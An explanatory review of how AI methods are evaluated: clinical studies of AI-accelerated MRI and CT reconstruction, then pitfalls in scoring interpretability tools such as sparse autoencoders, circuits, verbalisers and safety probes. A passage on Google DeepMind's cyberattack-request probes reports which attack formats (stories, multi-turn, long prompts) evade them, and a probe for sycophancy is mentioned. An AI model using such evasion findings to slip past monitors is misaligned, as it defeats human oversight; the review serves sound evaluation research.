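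*Clinical evaluation of an AI-accelerated two-minute multi-shot EPI protocol*, by Clifford, Conklin and colleagues, describes a two-minute brain examination that combines a learned reconstruction with echo-planar imaging, a technique that collects many lines of k-space after each radio pulse. Neuroradiologists judged its noise, contrast and visibility of lesions similar to those of a ten-minute examination. Several members of the team worked for Siemens. The scans were truly shorter, so the study avoids the doubts that arise when researchers simulate a fast scan by deleting data from a complete one, but its result applies to the whole protocol and not only to the reconstruction. The protocol's level of denoising can be adjusted to suit different radiologists, so a hospital can choose a stronger setting than the one a study tested, and the CT results show that preference is a poor guide to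 the right strength. Siemens Healthineers now offers a brain protocol of this type with less than two minutes of scanning and less than five minutes on the table.

*Ultrafast Brain MRI at 3 T for MS* (Schuhholz, Ruff and colleagues, 2024) tested a 51-second sequence with learned reconstruction on 17 people with multiple sclerosis, a disease that leaves many small inflamed patches in the brain. Among 568 lesions, detection did not differ significantly from that on a conventional three-dimensional scan viewed in slices of the same orientation. Counting individual lesions, an average of 33 per person, is a harder test than making one diagnosis per patient. But the lesions come from only 17 brains, and two of the seven authors worked for Siemens.

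The failures in these studies are mostly visible. *Ultra-Fast Sub-Minute Brain MRI with Deep-Learning-reconstruction for Anesthesia-Free Emergency Imaging in Children* tested sequences of at most 47 seconds on children, who often need anaesthesia to lie still for an ordinary scan. The readers mostly reported good to excellent confidence in their diagnoses. The high acceleration caused artefacts in 13 of 36 cases, and restlessness can make these worse. The team considers this manageable because the radiographer can see the problem and repeat the sequence in under a minute. However, the readers' confidence does not measure accuracy, because a radiologist may be equally confident about an image from which a lesion is missing.

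In *Deep Learning Enhances Fast Brain MRI*, a network made fast brain images closer in quality to conventional ones. Artefacts already in the fast images remained, and a grid pattern appeared in some slices. Every patient in the study also had a conventional scan, which provided a comparison. The hospital ran the fast sequence first so that it would have some images if a patient could not tolerate the rest.

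Studies outside the brain often assess only image quality. *Qualitative and quantitative assessment of accelerated liver diffusion-weighted imaging using deep-learning reconstruction* concludes that a variational network can maintain image quality in cancer patients at a moderate acceleration and still give good quality at a higher one. Measurements of water diffusion, which doctors use to help judge tumours, differed slightly from those of conventional scans, but the paper says the difference may not be clinically significant.

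### How far radiologists will accept acceleration

Radmanesh, Muckley and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Acceleration Limits of Deep Learning Variational Network–based Two-dimensional Brain MRI*, tested how far scans can be accelerated before a learned reconstruction stops being useful. They trained a variational network on 5,847 brain scans and tested it on 558 scans from New York University. They simulated accelerations of up to 100× by deleting lines from complete scans, which at 100× leaves only 3 lines of a 320-line scan.

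Radiologists then judged a sample of 69 scans. They found all 69 good enough for general diagnosis at up to 4× acceleration. For screening, where the aim is to find conspicuous disease and doubtful cases can be sent for a full scan, they found 65 (94%) good enough at up to 14×. The 4× limit is consistent with the 2020 fastMRI challenge, in which several radiologists rejected all the images at 8×.

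These ratings record whether an image looks sufficient, and the liver studies show why that differs from counting the lesions it preserves. At 14×, an image could look adequate but be missing a small abnormality. The team's tests on unfamiliar images give some reassurance that the network was not simply reproducing brains it had seen. Even at 100×, it could produce images substantially different from any in its training set.

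Radmanesh and colleagues also used repeated random simulations to estimate a reconstruction's error from the undersampled data alone, without a complete scan for comparison. At accelerations between 2× and 20×, the estimates accounted for more than half of the variation in the true PSNR and mean squared error. A scanner could use such an estimate to flag a generally poor reconstruction, but it would be much less useful for detecting a lost lesion, which hardly changes either score.

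### What a study of 66 patients can rule out

Most of these studies are too small to detect a rare failure. Suppose that a reconstruction causes a wrong diagnosis in a share p of patients. The chance that a study of n patients contains no such case is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

so a study of 66 patients without a single failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of 4.5%. With one disagreement in 66, as in the two-minute protocol, the limit is about 7%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a team would need about 300 patients and no failures.

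Only patients with lesions count towards n when a study measures missed lesions. If one emergency patient in ten had a small fresh stroke, a hospital would have to scan about 3,000 people twice to find the 300 that the calculation requires. A trial could instead recruit only patients with known disease, as the liver studies did, but the readers would then expect to find something, and the result might not apply to ordinary patients.

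The liver studies avoid this problem because each patient had several lesions (an average of 7.9 in Oslo) and the effect was large enough to see without thousands of patients, with detection falling from 83% to 59%. But lesions in one liver are not independent, and the studies did not measure how many patients would have received different treatment. Missing an eleventh metastasis may not change a patient's treatment, but missing the only one could, because an operation might be planned around it.

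### How products reach hospitals

Çukur and colleagues write that clinical validation of a reconstruction method should show that its images support accurate diagnosis and appropriate treatment. They consider monitoring after approval critical for finding problems in particular hospitals or groups of patients.

In the United States, reconstruction software usually reaches the market through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The evidence can consist largely of phantom measurements and image comparisons, and it need not include a trial in which radiologists look for disease in patients scanned twice.

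Patient studies tend to come out after the product they test. Njølstad and colleagues recruited their first patients in October 2020 and published in April 2025. By then, as they note, learned reconstruction from several manufacturers was increasingly used in clinical practice, and findings on its potential for dose reduction still conflicted.

The training of a commercial network can also resemble the laboratory tests described earlier. *High-resolution deep learning-reconstructed T2-weighted imaging for the improvement of image quality* describes the training of one that runs on Siemens MRI scanners. Researchers used about 10,000 slices of heads, pelvises and knees from volunteers, and simulated fast scans by deleting three quarters of the data. They trained the network to minimise pixel error and maximise structural similarity. Volunteers probably have fewer tumours and injuries than patients.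 This does not show that the network loses lesions, but direct evidence about lesions has to come from later studies of patients.

### Why missed lesions rarely come to light

If the hospital in Oslo had scanned its 44 patients only once, at the medium dose and with the network, its radiologists would have found 227 lesions in clear images with little noise. They would have had no reason to suspect that a standard scan would have shown another 62.

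Some of those lesions would have grown and appeared on a later scan. The radiologist would probably report them as new metastases, which doctors often take as a sign that a treatment has stopped working. Anyone who looked at the first scan again and found a faint trace would probably conclude that the radiologist had overlooked it. If the reconstruction had erased the lesion completely, there would be no trace to find. To show that the software was at fault, the hospital would have to reconstruct the first scan with another method, but scanners usually delete the raw data long before a follow-up examination.

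An invented structure is somewhat easier to detect, since a suspicious one normally leads to another test. But if that test is normal, the first finding looks like any other false alarm, such as the vessels and bile ducts that readers in Oslo mistook for lesions with both methods. An invented structure that resembles normal anatomy leads to no further test.

Adverse-event databases and published case reports include only errors that someone noticed and traced to the reconstruction. A low number of reports could therefore mean that the problem is rare, or that it is common but goes unnoticed. Reviews can also leave such cases out. Mai and colleagues excluded records that mentioned "case report" from their database searches, so their 263 studies probably do not include accounts of a single patient's lost lesion. The patient studies above also do not show how often a reconstruction erases a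 lesion in routine care.

Hospitals could collect some of the missing evidence without scanning anyone twice. A CT scanner can reconstruct the same raw data with both a network and filtered back projection, which adds no radiation, and a second radiologist could read a random sample of the filtered back projection images. This would reveal lesions that the network had removed, but not those that a lower dose had hidden from both methods. In MRI, deleting lines of raw data from an ordinary scan tests the network but not the faster acquisition. Part of the sample would therefore need a second scan, which would take about ten minutes per patient for the brain.

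## Interpretability methods scored on cleaned activations

A hospital that keeps only the finished images cannot check later what a reconstruction left out. Interpretability researchers rarely have this problem, because anyone who has the neural network can run the same text through it again and record the same activations. But many researchers clean the activations before scoring a method on them, by dropping extreme values, rescaling the rest, or keeping only the inputs that suit the test. This can greatly raise or lower the score, and a method that works on cleaned activations can fail on raw ones.

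### Activations, autoencoders and probes

Most of this research concerns language models, which predict the next word of a text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, an activation has 768 numbers. A single number seldom has a clear meaning, so researchers look for directions, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers. They hope some of these correspond to things a person would recognise, such as French text or a request for something harmful.

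A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few such directions:

z = TopK(ReLU(W(x − m) + b)),  x̂ = m + Dz

Here x is the activation and m is a fixed vector near the average activation. W and b turn x into a long list of scores, ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. Each column of D is a direction the SAE has learned, called a feature, and x̂ is the sum of the features that remain active. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Like compressed sensing, the method assumes that a few numbers can describe the data well.

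The usual score is the variance explained, which is 1 minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation and the sums run over all the tokens in the test. The FVU is the square of the NRMSE used for images, except that the denominator measures distance from the average. Both sums contain squared lengths, so a few very long activations can determine the result.

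A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activation by a vector of trained weights w and averages over the n tokens of the text:

f = (1/n) Σ wᵀxⱼ

If f is above a threshold, the probe flags the text.

### What researchers do to the data first

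Published methods sections describe several kinds of cleaning:

- **Dropping tokens.** *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses no activations from the markers at the start and end of a text or from padding. The makers of Qwen Scope, a similar collection for Alibaba's Qwen models, removed activations of extreme length. According to Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, they did not publish the cutoff.
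- **Rescaling and centring.** *Gemma Scope* divides all activations by one fixed number. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) rescales GPT-2's activations to a length of √768, or about 28. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.
- **Selecting inputs.** Some researchers keep only the questions that the model answers correctly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) analyses this practice in tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.
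- **Building balanced or templated data.** *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a probe for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. In every example a professor states a belief and asks the model for its view, and the training set has 1,368 examples of each class.

Not every paper cleans its activations. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains on raw activations from the fourth layer of Pythia-70M, a small model, at all 128 positions of each text.

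### One outlier among a hundred activations

Suppose a test set has 100 activations with an average of zero. Ninety-nine of them have a squared length of 1 and one has a squared length of 901, so the squared lengths add up to 1,000. An SAE that leaves a squared error of 0.2 on each ordinary activation and returns zero for the outlier has a total error of 99 × 0.2 + 901 = 920.8, so it explains about 8% of the variance. If the researcher drops the outlier, the total error is 19.8 out of 99 and the same SAE explains 80%.

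| What the SAE reconstructs | All 100 activations | Outlier dropped | Every activation rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activations only | 8% | 80% | 79% |
| The outlier only | 90% | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 98% | 80% | 80% |

Dropping the outlier raises the score of an SAE that cannot reconstruct it and lowers the score of one that can. Rescaling has almost the same effect, because the outlier then counts no more than any other activation. The 98% score for the SAE that reconstructs both is correct, but most of it comes from a single vector, and the SAE still loses a fifth of the variance in the other 99.

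### Outliers in real models

Language models do produce such outliers, called massive activations, in which a few numbers are far larger than the rest. Delisle and Tan summarise earlier work which found that a model's early layers create them, often at the first token of a text, and that later layers direct much of their attention to those tokens. The outliers' values hardly depend on what the text says, so they point in nearly the same direction. That direction becomes the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. In the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan tested, it accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

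They call everything outside this direction the content and score it separately. If w₁ is the share of variance along the first principal component, then

FVU(total) = w₁ · FVU(first component) + (1 − w₁) · FVU(content)

An SAE reconstructs the first component almost perfectly, so its total error is roughly the content error (its error on the remaining variance) multiplied by 1 − w₁, where w₁ is the first component's share of the total variance. In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 99.888%. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on it explained 99.96% of the total variance, which is the usual score, but left 33% of the content variance unexplained. On Pythia-70M, at the layer that *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* uses, the content error was 5.5 times the total error.

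Even the length of the test texts can change the score. Delisle and Tan evaluated a public SAE for Pythia-160M on texts of 128 and 2,049 tokens. It explained 97.6% of the variance on the short texts and 88.1% on the long ones, although its content error was slightly lower on the long texts (0.178 against 0.194). The explained variance fell because longer texts have a smaller share of first tokens, whose variance is easy to explain.

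The problem also affects vision models. In DINOv2, some image patches have very long activations, and the first component holds 96% of the variance. An SAE explained 98.7% of the total variance. Another version of DINOv2 has extra tokens, called registers, that can store the information that otherwise goes into those patches. On that version, the SAE explained only 57%. The content error rose far less, from 0.34 to 0.44, so most of the drop in explained variance came from the missing outliers.

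The gap between content error and total error varies among released SAEs. Under the cleaning that each collection uses, the median content error was only 2% to 5% higher than the total error for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. It was about twice the total error for the newer Gemma Scope 2, and 99 times the total error for Qwen Scope, which was scored on all activations. The 99.96% for Qwen-2.5-7B comes from Delisle and Tan's own SAEs, trained on data that they had centred but not filtered.

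### When dropping the first token is enough

Researchers often drop the first token because they expect the outliers to be there. Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variance remained along the first component afterwards.

| Model | Share of variance, all tokens | Share of variance, first token dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without the start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
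| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The step works for GPT-2 but does almost nothing for Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. For Llama, its effect depends on whether the software adds a start marker before the text. A researcher who copies the step from a GPT-2 study could therefore leave nearly all the outliers in the data without noticing.

Dropping the first token can also change which features look important. Researchers often rank features by how much the model's predictions worsen when they remove each one. In GPT-2, only 5.5% of the 50 highest-ranked features reappeared when Delisle and Tan trained another SAE from a different random start. When they left the first token out of the ranking, 70% did. The SAEs were the same in both rankings, so the difference comes entirely from the tokens used for scoring.

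### Filtering by length

Delisle and Tan tried to reproduce the filter that Qwen Scope's makers had used. They removed activations with norms more than 5, 10 or 20 times the median. At the first two layers in the table, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the test data. The scores below are for the sparser SAE at each layer, with the cutoff at 10 times the median.

| Layer of Qwen3-8B | Variance explained, all activations | Variance explained, outliers removed |
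|---|---|---|
| 7 | −2% | 76% |
| 18 | 77% | 67% |
| 30 | 93% | 72% |

At layer 7, the SAE reconstructs the outliers so badly that the unfiltered score is below zero, so always returning the average activation would give a smaller error. At layers 18 and 30, it reconstructs the outliers better than the ordinary activations, so removing them lowers the score. Both cases from the worked example therefore occur in SAEs from the same collection. At layer 30, a cutoff of 20 times the median removes nothing, and the score stays at 93%. A reader who doesn't know the cutoff cannot tell which score to compare with a published one.

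In another experiment, Delisle and Tan removed outliers (activations longer than ten times the median) from the training data only. They trained SAEs on four models, with and without the outliers, and scored all of them on the same test texts.

| Model | Trained on all data, scored on all tokens | Trained on filtered data, scored on all tokens | Trained on all data, scored on ordinary tokens | Trained on filtered data, scored on ordinary tokens |
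|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.6% | −253% | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 99.1% | 92.0% | 87.1% | 87.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 68.5% | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.6% | −544% | 82.6% | 82.8% |

The two ways of training gave almost the same scores on ordinary tokens, but training on filtered data gave much worse scores when tested on all tokens. A researcher who filtered both the training and the test data would therefore not see the problem.

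Filtering outliers out of an SAE's training data affects the model's predictions as well as the score. Delisle and Tan replaced the models' own activations with the SAEs' reconstructions and measured how well the models still predicted the next token. For GPT-2, the average loss was 4.11 with the SAE trained on all data and 5.32 with the one trained on filtered data. With the second SAE, the model typically gave the correct token less than a third of the probability that it gave with the first. The outliers therefore carry something that the model uses to predict the next token, even though they reveal little about the text.

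The team's remedy is to remove the first component from every activation, train the SAE on the rest, and add the component back before the model continues. This reduced the content error by 0.8% to 33.9% relative to an ordinary SAE in all nine models they compared. One reason is that an ordinary SAE uses nearly all of its 64 active features to represent the first component on outliers. The remedy uses one extra number per token. When the team compensated by giving the SAE one fewer feature, the remedy kept 68% to 99% of the improvement in the four models they checked.

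### Prompts that the model answers correctly

Keeping only correct answers, which seems sensible if the aim is to explain how a model does a task, can bias a score because correctness may be related to what the score measures. Suppose a model's written reasoning is faithful on 60 of 100 questions, and it answers 54 of those 60 and 20 of the other 40 correctly. The true rate of faithful reasoning is 60%, but among the 74 correct answers it is 54/74, or 73%. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* derives a formula for this bias and argues that judging each reasoning step more accurately doesn't remove it.

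Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, made a similar measurement for circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers believe perform particular tasks. To test a circuit, researchers replace the activations outside it, for example with averages over other inputs, and check whether the network still gives the same answers. One common task is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is Anna. Zhang and colleagues built these sentences from 15 families of templates and scored four published or automatically found circuits in GPT-2 separately on the sentences the model got right and those it got wrong.

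When activations were replaced with averages, the circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand matched 99.5% of the correct answers and 15.2% of the errors. This circuit explains how the model succeeds, but it chose the right name on most of the sentences where GPT-2 chose the wrong one, so researchers could not use it to find out why the model failed on those sentences.

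The team had to score GPT-2's errors separately to see this difference, because an ordinary average would hardly have shown it. In one of the team's test sets, GPT-2 made 225 errors in 26,000 sentences (0.9%). At that rate, the hand-made circuit's overall agreement would be about 98.8%, against 99.5% on correct answers alone. PSNR likewise changes little when a reconstruction gets a small lesion wrong.

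Some of the gap arises because models often make errors when two answers have nearly equal scores, and any small disturbance can then change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared correct and wrong answers whose competing scores were equally close, several gaps on multiple-choice science questions became much smaller. In one setting with Llama, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors. The gaps for the sentences with names remained. Part of the missing computation was recoverable. Adding 63 components to the hand-made circuit, each an attention head at a particular position, raised its agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points.

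Filters do not always change a conclusion. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests whether tools that read a model's activations help to judge claims about what would change the model's answer. The main test used three filters, one of which removed between a third and two thirds of the claims as too vague. The study also ran the test without filters, which raised the number of claims for one model from 1,294 to 4,433. Scores were a few points lower, and the tools still gave no advantage over reading the conversation.

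### Methods that fail outside their training data

Cleaning also includes choosing the text from which researchers collect activations. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small models to match brackets in strings such as "([]{})". They then simplified the vectors from which the model computes its attention. One method kept only the directions with the most variance in 1,000 training strings, and another replaced each vector with the nearest of a few typical ones. They compared the simplified model's answers with those of the original.

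On strings with structures seen in training, a simplified model that kept only four of 32 directions almost always gave the same answer as the original. On structures absent from training, the original was still nearly perfect but the simplified model often gave different answers, so someone who had studied only the simplified model would have underestimated the original.

A further simplification, which forces the model to attend to exactly one earlier bracket, instead slightly improved accuracy on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original model was right about 75% of the time. The team also trained larger models on Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on other programming languages than on Java, by an amount that depended on what the model had to predict.

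SAEs can have the same weakness. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report by Kissane and colleagues, examines the refusal direction, which earlier work had found in chatbot activations and linked to refusing harmful requests. An SAE trained on a small Qwen chatbot's activations from ordinary web text could not rebuild this direction from a few meaningful features, but one trained on the same chatbot's activations from chat conversations could. The difference came from the text used to collect the activations. A high score for variance explained on web text would not have shown the failure.

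*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) adds random typing errors to text and finds that, as the share of misspelled words grows, more SAE features that were inactive on the clean text become active in GPT-2. Users make typing errors, so an SAE that researchers have checked only on edited text may be less reliable on real conversations.

### Probes on short examples and long prompts

Probes provide the clearest test of whether results on curated data hold in use, because companies already run them on user requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training attacks included synthetic multi-turn conversations and short prompts that security experts had written or selected. For the test, the team also hid attacks in very long prompts filled with code. The long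 prompts without attacks were real coding requests that the team had padded with code in the same way, and they averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
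| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens, which explains the first row. Suppose the 1,000 tokens of an attack score +5 each and tokens of ordinary code score −1. Alone, the attack averages +5. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is (5,000 − 899,000)/900,000, or about −0.99, and the probe does not flag it. Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but gives a long ordinary prompt many more chances to cause a false alarm. The team selected a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window average. It performed nearly as well as the probe trained on long prompts, whose training cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

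The new design did not fix failures caused by other changes in the data. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several conversation turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The long attacks are simulated, like the fast scans in most MRI tests. The real traffic in the test was ordinary requests, and the study does not report how many real attacks the probes catch.

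Accuracy on balanced classes can also hide how often a probe's flags would be wrong when attacks are rare. The simplest probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and raised false alarms on 1.05% of ordinary short prompts. In a test set with equal numbers of both, about 99% of the prompts it flags would be attacks. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the probe would raise about 105 false alarms per 10,000 requests and catch the one attack 86% of the time, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. Kramár and colleagues allow for this by counting a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set the threshold.

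### Comparison with padding and JPEG compression

The interpretability papers do not seem to compare their cleaning steps with those used in medical imaging. Delisle and Tan suggest testing other interpretability methods for the same weakness, and Friedman and colleagues mention related difficulties in neuroscience. In imaging, Shimron and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no earlier study of inverse crimes in machine learning. The comparison that follows is therefore an inference from two separate sets of experiments.

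Outliers can be easy to reconstruct, like the extra values that come from zero padding, so scores can be inflated on raw data and lower on cleaned data. An SAE needs very few features to reproduce a direction that is nearly the same for every outlier, and its accuracy on the outliers then dominates the total score. Scoring the content separately is like cropping padded k-space back to the block that the scanner measured.

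Like JPEG compression, rescaling changes the reference if nobody reverses it. The outlier in the worked example has a squared length of 901, so its length is about 30. Once the outlier is rescaled to length 1, an SAE might reproduce it with zero error. But putting that output back into the model would replace a vector of length about 30 with one of length 1, a squared error of about 29² = 841, or 93% of the outlier's squared length. Software can avoid this by storing the original length and restoring it, as Delisle and Tan did in their own tests of rescaling.

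Some cleaning steps are harmless. Multiplying every activation by the same number c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the FVU by c², so the score stays the same. *Gemma Scope* builds this factor into the SAE's weights after training, so users can apply the SAE to raw activations. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) does the same with the mean and standard deviation of its training data.

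| Cleaning step | Does it make the test easier? | Does it change the reference? | Does it also happen in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed scale, or subtracting the mean | No | No, if reversed | Yes, if the weights include it |
| Dropping first tokens or outliers | Easier or harder, depending on how well the SAE reconstructs them | No | Only if users also leave those tokens alone |
| Rescaling each activation separately | Easier or harder, as above | Yes, unless the original length is restored | Only if users do the same |
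| Removing the first component and adding it back | No, the content is the harder part | No, once it is back | Yes |
| Keeping only correct answers | Often easier | No | No, users do not know in advance which answers are correct |
| Balanced or templated probe data | Usually easier | No | No |

Dropping outliers or wrong answers is closer to Leuschner and colleagues leaving out patients with noisy scans than to padding or compression. The reference for the remaining cases is correct, but the result does not apply to the excluded cases.

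The simplest probe failed on long prompts because it did not use information they still contained. Other probe designs, trained on the same short prompts, missed only 2% to 3% of the long attacks. The 47% drop for networks trained on padded MRI data had a different cause, and probably came mostly from losing the advantage of an easier test.

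## Interpretability methods that return plausible but unsupported content

A method can also mislead on raw activations if it adds content of its own. An MRI network fills the null space with anatomy it learned from other patients. Language models now write many of the explanations in interpretability research, and they have learned a great deal about text before they receive any activations. The content of a sensible explanation may come from the network under study, the prompt that network was processing, or the explaining model's own training.

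Researchers can separate these sources with tests like those in imaging. They can compare the method with a simple baseline, or plant a fact in the network and check whether it appears in the explanation, much as Antun and colleagues drew card symbols on a brain scan. They can also remove a piece of information and check whether the explanation changes.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

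A sparse autoencoder often has tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label, so researchers give a language model the passages in which a feature is most active and ask it to write a label. They then score the label with tests such as fuzzing, in which a language model receives passages with some tokens marked and must use the label to tell whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

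Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores can tell a trained network from one that has learned nothing. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
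- the same random model with the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token, left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a noise control, which is the trained model with a new random vector in place of the embedding every time a token occurs

Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens with 32 features active at a time, and 100 randomly chosen features were scored. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also much closer between the trained and random versions than between either and the noise control. In the smallest models, the random versions had lower label scores than the trained one, and this gap narrowed as model size increased. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results.

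Features from a random network can get good labels because the network still represents the same word in roughly the same way each time, so an SAE can assign a feature to that word. One feature from the largest model, before any training, was active on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. A label that simply named the word would be accurate and would score well. The noise control lacks such features because the same word has a different vector each time. Unlike an invented blood vessel, these labels can be accurate, but it is a mistake to conclude from a high score that the network has learned a concept.

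Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained models had many features that were both spread over different tokens and well described by their labels. The team calls this analysis preliminary.

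The study by Heap and colleagues covers one family of models, and it does not show that SAEs find nothing of value in trained networks. They cite an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues in which label scores did separate a trained one-layer model from a random one. Researchers can use a random network as a baseline to subtract the part of a score that needs no learning, but few published scores include this baseline.

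### Descriptions that need only the prompt

Other methods skip the features and ask a language model to describe an activation directly. The describing model, called a verbaliser, receives an activation from the target model in place of a word and answers a question about it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into an unmodified language model. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser on questions and answers about activations, then gives it the activations of the whole prompt.

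Earlier researchers had tested these methods on simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the prompt. Li and colleagues added a baseline in which the same kind of model received the prompt and the question as text but no activations. The table gives the average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

| Target model | LIT | Patchscopes | Prompt text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
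| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method had a higher average than the baseline, but on Llama, LIT was significantly better for two kinds of fact and significantly worse for one.

The verbaliser never receives the prompt, so the team also checked whether the prompt could be recovered from the activations. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations at layer 15. An ordinary Llama model then answered the questions from the rebuilt text, and its accuracy over the six kinds of fact averaged 0.64, the same as LIT's. LIT could therefore have reached its score by working out the prompt and answering from its own knowledge. The experiment does not prove that LIT does this, but it shows that the benchmark cannot rule it out.

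### Facts that only one of the models has learned

To find out which model's knowledge the descriptions contain, Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes, including country and favourite food, and trained the target model on their biographies. In the first version of the data, the attributes suited the names, so a model could guess the country from the name, and LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, the figure fell to 3%. The high score had come from what is typical for such names, just as a reconstruction network can fill a gap with typical anatomy.

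In a third version, the attributes were invented as well. The team varied which of the two models had learned these facts. The table shows averages over the six attributes.

| Which model had learned the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Only the verbaliser | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The bottom row shows the removal test, in which the target had learned nothing about these people. A faithful description of its activations could not have contained their attributes, yet the descriptions were about as accurate as when the target had learned them. The accuracy depended on the verbaliser's training, not the target's.

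The last two rows come from a version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, so a verbaliser that had learned the list could guess correctly about a tenth of the time. The first row comes from a version with more possible answers, which makes a score of zero more likely. A linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, so the facts may have been hard for any method to read from those activations, much like an inserted detail that is too faint to recover in an image.

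Newer verbalisers have broader training. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes question-answering verbalisers trained on about a million examples, then applied without further training to fine-tuned versions of the target model. But a question can suggest its own answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a study in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check.

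### Explanations scored by reconstruction

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic method with a built-in check that resembles data consistency. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model, the verbaliser, writes a short text about an activation, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. On three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

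This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. Without preparatory training, the verbaliser produced nonsense, so the team first trained both parts on another Claude model's summaries of the texts that produced the activations.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports what happens when those summaries are false. The experimenters trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one on ordinary summaries and one on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. Claude then judged the claims in the explanations of 1,000 new texts.

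| First trained on | Variance explained | Plausible claims before reconstruction training | Plausible claims after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstruct activations almost equally well, although 99.3% of the second one's claims are implausible. This is probably in part because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns that word, still reached 67%. The experimenters also suggest that the reconstructor can learn what a false claim stands for if the verbaliser uses it consistently, such as always mentioning Portuguese fishing villages when the text is about textile workshops.

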